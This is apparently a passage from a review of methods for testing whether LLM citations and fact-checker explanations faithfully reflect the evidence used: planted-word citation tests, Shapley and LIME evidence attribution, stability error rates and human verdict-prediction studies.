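Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits two of the three Wikipedia datasets, but the combined share for all three is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Across all four datasets, the share is 8.6%. The paper's pooled figure of 10.7% does not match these counts.

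The new control does not explain why these rates are so much lower than 57%. For passages that were relevant but uncited, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always picked the most probable token, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence.

Part of the gap comes from how cases were counted. Khan and Bhuyan included every case, whether or not the statement reappeared. If it reappeared in 60% of cases, counting only those would raise their 14% to about 23%. The citation format may matter more. Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, so the altered document could appear alongside the original source. Qwen could cite only one, so the altered passage had to replace the source, which is harder to bring about and more misleading when it happens. The two models also differ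 in size and training.

The control matters much more for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Without planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited. Without that comparison, the rate of 79% to 90% after planting would look like severe post-rationalization. When only citations for the sentence in question were counted, the effect of planting was 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations to the same statement, so citations elsewhere in the answer probably did not inflate their 55%.

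Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewards correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so it may have missed smaller ones. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they were trained to search. Still, the result makes sense, because a model rewarded for correct answers gets the same reward whichever passage it cites. The same would apply to a fact-checker trained only on the accuracy of its verdicts.

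### What a moved citation shows

The planting test measures how easily a few words can attract a citation. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be lower than the test's result, because the model may really have used the article about Ledger that it cited before the planting. The share could also be higher, since a model that answers from memory would pass the test if it cited the correct article both times.

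Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may just be following its instructions, since it was told to use only the passages and that one does contain the planted words. They did not check by hand how often this applies. This explanation seems less convincing when the planted text is a fragment like "Heath Ledger plays the", which does not name a role or a film.

A further assumption, which Wallat and colleagues state, is that the inserted words do not change how the model reaches its answer. If they do, the second run is weak evidence about the first. Checking this would require examining the model's internal states, which neither study did.

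Both studies are about question answering, where a citation supports a statement in the answer. A fact-checker also returns a verdict, which could depend on evidence that the explanation never cites. Testing this requires changing the evidence and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Removing evidence from a fact-checker

Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, kept the claim fixed, ran fact-checkers on many different subsets of the evidence, and recorded how the output changed. They used two standard tools to turn these changes into a score for each piece of evidence. LIME removes pieces at random and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and give each piece its average effect over all the orders in which the pieces could be added. Both produce an approximation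 of this form:

output for the verdict ≈ intercept + sum of the contributions of all evidence pieces

The invented figures below show how Shapley values would work for the Dickens claim.

| Evidence given to the model | Probability of "refuted" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| date of *The Pickwick Papers* only | 0.55 |
| date of *Oliver Twist* only | 0.60 |
| both dates | 0.95 |

The date of *The Pickwick Papers* adds 0.05 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.20. The date of *Oliver Twist* adds 0.10 or 0.40, for an average of 0.25. The intercept, which is the probability before the model receives any evidence, is 0.50, and the three numbers add up to 0.95. An explanation that shows both dates would be fully supported, even though the intercept accounts for more than half of the final probability.

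Averaging over orders also helps with duplicate evidence. If two sentences state the same fact, removing only one may not change the verdict, so neither would appear to matter in a test that removes one sentence at a time. Shapley values divide the credit between the two sentences.

Bussotti and colleagues applied both tools to three fact-checkers. They trained two small models, RoBERTa and GFCE, for the task and only prompted the third, Llama 3.1 70B, which is a general LLM. The claims came from four public collections, and the evidence mixed relevant and irrelevant pieces. Relevant pieces usually contributed more than irrelevant ones, except when the verdict was "not enough information", where the intercept was larger.

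On a version of the FEVEROUS dataset with only two possible verdicts, RoBERTa's "refuted" verdicts depended mainly on relevant evidence. For its "supported" verdicts, the intercept was typically the only term clearly different from zero. The researchers suggest that RoBERTa may return "supported" whenever it finds nothing that refutes the claim. If so, an explanation that showed a supporting sentence beside the verdict would give the wrong reason for it, even if the sentence was genuine and relevant.

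On AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, the intercept dominated for all of RoBERTa's verdicts, and the same was true of GFCE. When either model returned "not enough information" on this dataset, a single piece of evidence often contributed strongly to that verdict. This is odd because adding evidence should not normally make the information insufficient. The researchers attribute it to the small number of claims with that label in the training data.

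Evidence seemed to matter more to Llama 3.1 70B than to the smaller models, and the influence was spread over more pieces of evidence. This is encouraging because a large model has more knowledge it could use instead of the evidence. But each Llama explanation used only 100 samples, compared with 500 for the smaller models, and Bussotti and colleagues treat these results as rough indications.

A large intercept does not prove that a model answered from memory. Because the claim is the same in every run, the intercept also includes the effect of the claim's wording and any general preference for one verdict. A model with no stored information about the claim that returned "supported" by default would also have a large intercept.

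### Agreement with annotators is not reliance

The same study checked whether the scores picked out the evidence that human annotators had marked as relevant. SHAP and LIME did this better than GFCE's built-in explainer in 13 of 15 comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was prompted to list the useful evidence along with its verdict, did best overall.

These results are useful for finding relevant evidence, but they do not measure whether the fact-checker relied on that evidence. If a fact-checker based its verdict on an irrelevant sentence, a perfect attribution method would highlight that sentence and score lower because the annotators had not chosen it. Claude could likewise list all the right sentences without having used them. Bussotti and colleagues make this point about the LLMs' own selections. They could not run SHAP or LIME on Claude because each explanation would take hundreds of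 paid requests.

Krishna and colleagues compared the evidence words in ProoFVer's proofs with the words that human annotators had changed when writing 300 claims. The overlap (F1) was 93.28%, compared with 87.61% for highlights taken from the attention weights of CorefBERT, an ordinary neural classifier. The proofs are therefore plausible, because they highlight words that people consider important, but the test does not show that ProoFVer's verdicts depend on those words.

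Attribution can also guide an explanation as the model writes it. *Faithful Serum* (Alon et al.) does this, and uses counterfactual tests to check whether explanations match the evidence behind a decision. Guiding the explanation addresses the verdict's reliance on evidence more directly than asking the model for a better explanation, but the result can only be as accurate as the attribution. If the attribution method gives one sentence credit that belongs to a related one, the model could write a fluent explanation based on the wrong sentence.

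Such tests are practical for many fact-checkers. Five evidence sentences have 2⁵ = 32 possible subsets, so a developer could run a system like Zero-NatVer on all of them and calculate exact Shapley values. Recording the alignment signals as well as the verdict would be most informative. If "refutes" still appeared after the developer removed the decisive sentence, that would suggest the keyword came from somewhere else.

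### Adding irrelevant evidence

A verdict should also stay the same when irrelevant evidence is added. Krishna and colleagues measured this for ProoFVer with the Stability Error Rate (SER), the percentage of claims for which adding superfluous text from the retriever changes a verdict of "supported" or "refuted".

ProoFVer's stability error rate (SER), which measures how often irrelevant text changes a verdict, was 6.21%, compared with 10.27% for CorefBERT and 12.35% for KGAT, two classifiers that used the same retriever. With a different retriever, the SER was 5.73% for ProoFVer and 9.36% for another classifier. Irrelevant text therefore changed ProoFVer's verdicts about 40% to 50% less often than the classifiers' verdicts.

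A fact-checker that ignored the evidence and guessed from the claim would have a perfect SER of 0%, so SER has to be read together with a test in which the evidence should change the verdict. Krishna and colleagues also used Symmetric FEVER, a set of counterfactual examples designed to expose fact-checkers that rely on patterns in the claim. The table shows accuracy before and after extra training on similar examples.

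| System | SER | Symmetric FEVER, before extra training | Symmetric FEVER, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | 6.21% | 81.70% | 85.88% |
| CorefBERT | 10.27% | 68.49% | 85.45% |
| KGAT | 12.35% | 65.73% | 84.94% |

ProoFVer did best on both tests, so its stability does not seem to come from ignoring the evidence. Its lead of 13.21 points on Symmetric FEVER almost disappeared after the extra training. But that training also lowered the scores of CorefBERT and KGAT on ordinary FEVER claims by more than nine points each, and ProoFVer's by less than three.

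It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from the proofs, because ProoFVer also differs from the classifiers in its underlying model and training data. The tests show that its verdicts respond to evidence in roughly the right way, but not that each verdict depended on the spans in its proof, since ProoFVer may still choose them to fit a guess. A more direct test would replace one of the displayed spans in the evidence and check whether the operator changes.

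Relying on evidence is also harmful when the evidence is poor. *REFLEX* (2026) reports that external evidence can amplify hallucination in a fact-checker. In Bussotti and colleagues' version of FEVEROUS, only 7% of the retrieved pieces of evidence were relevant, and retrieval found only 36% of the relevant pieces. A model that relied equally on everything retrieved would rely mostly on irrelevant material. Developers therefore need to test whether a fact-checker depends on the right evidence, and a high overall dependence on evidence could be a warning sign.

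### Predicting a verdict from its explanation

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Krishna and colleagues did this by having people predict ProoFVer's verdicts. The participants got 147 of 180 predictions right with the proofs and 125 of 180 without them.

The design makes it hard to know what caused the improvement. In the comparison condition, people read all five retrieved sentences, but with the proofs they saw only the sentences the proof had used. Some of the benefit may have come from removing irrelevant text, which a good search component could do without any proof. A fairer comparison would have shown the same selected sentences in both conditions.

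The choice of claims also limits what the study shows about ProoFVer's reasoning. ProoFVer, CorefBERT and KGAT had agreed on the verdict for each of the 60 claims, so anyone who correctly predicted ProoFVer's verdict also predicted those of two classifiers that use no proofs. The proofs helped people work out the verdict, but any clear argument for it would have done the same. For "not enough information" claims, the proofs raised the success rate only from 65% to 66.67%, and participants often filled gaps in the evidence with their own knowledge.

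It would be more revealing to test whether readers can use the explanation to predict the verdict when the evidence changes. If a fact-checker refutes a claim on the grounds that *Oliver Twist* appeared a year after *The Pickwick Papers*, a reader should predict that changing the date of *Oliver Twist* to 1835 would turn "refuted" into "supported". Running the model on the altered evidence would show whether the reader was right. An explanation could argue well for the original verdict and still lead readers to wrong predictions.

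### The dispute over self-explanations

A more optimistic view of models' self-explanations also rests on prediction, since a study from February 2026 found that such explanations help predict model behaviour. This is compatible with the failures above, because self-explanations could cite the wrong passage one time in seven and still be informative on average.

Explanations that help people predict a model's verdicts on average are less reassuring to a reader who wants to know whether a particular verdict depended on a particular passage. An explanation can also improve predictions without showing what evidence the model relied on. For example, it might reveal that the model is cautious about health claims, which would help someone predict other verdicts, without correctly identifying the sentence that led to the current verdict.

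A position paper from July 2026 goes further and disputes the tests themselves. There is good reason for doubt, because nobody has an independent record of a model's reasoning to check a test against. Wallat and colleagues name this lack of ground truth as a main obstacle. Each test must instead assume that inserting words leaves the model's process unchanged, that removing a sentence leaves an otherwise normal input, or that a model contradicts itself only if it relied on what someone contradicted. The last assumption is doubtful for LLMs, since a model may simply follow the newest statement in its input.

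These objections carry more weight against broad claims about a model's "reasoning" than against the narrow claim that its verdict depends on the evidence. A developer can change the date given for *Oliver Twist* and see whether the verdict changes, without any theory of how the model reasons. If the verdict stays the same, the model either did not use the date or did not account for its significance, and both are faults in a fact-checker.

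A change of verdict is harder to interpret. It shows that the evidence can override the model's memory when the two conflict. In the original case they agree, since the evidence and the model's training data probably both put *The Pickwick Papers* first. Either might have been enough to produce "refuted", and the changed case does not show which one did. Testing the model on recent events or invented people, which it has no memory of, would remove this ambiguity, but the results might not apply to the familiar claims that fact-checkers often receive.
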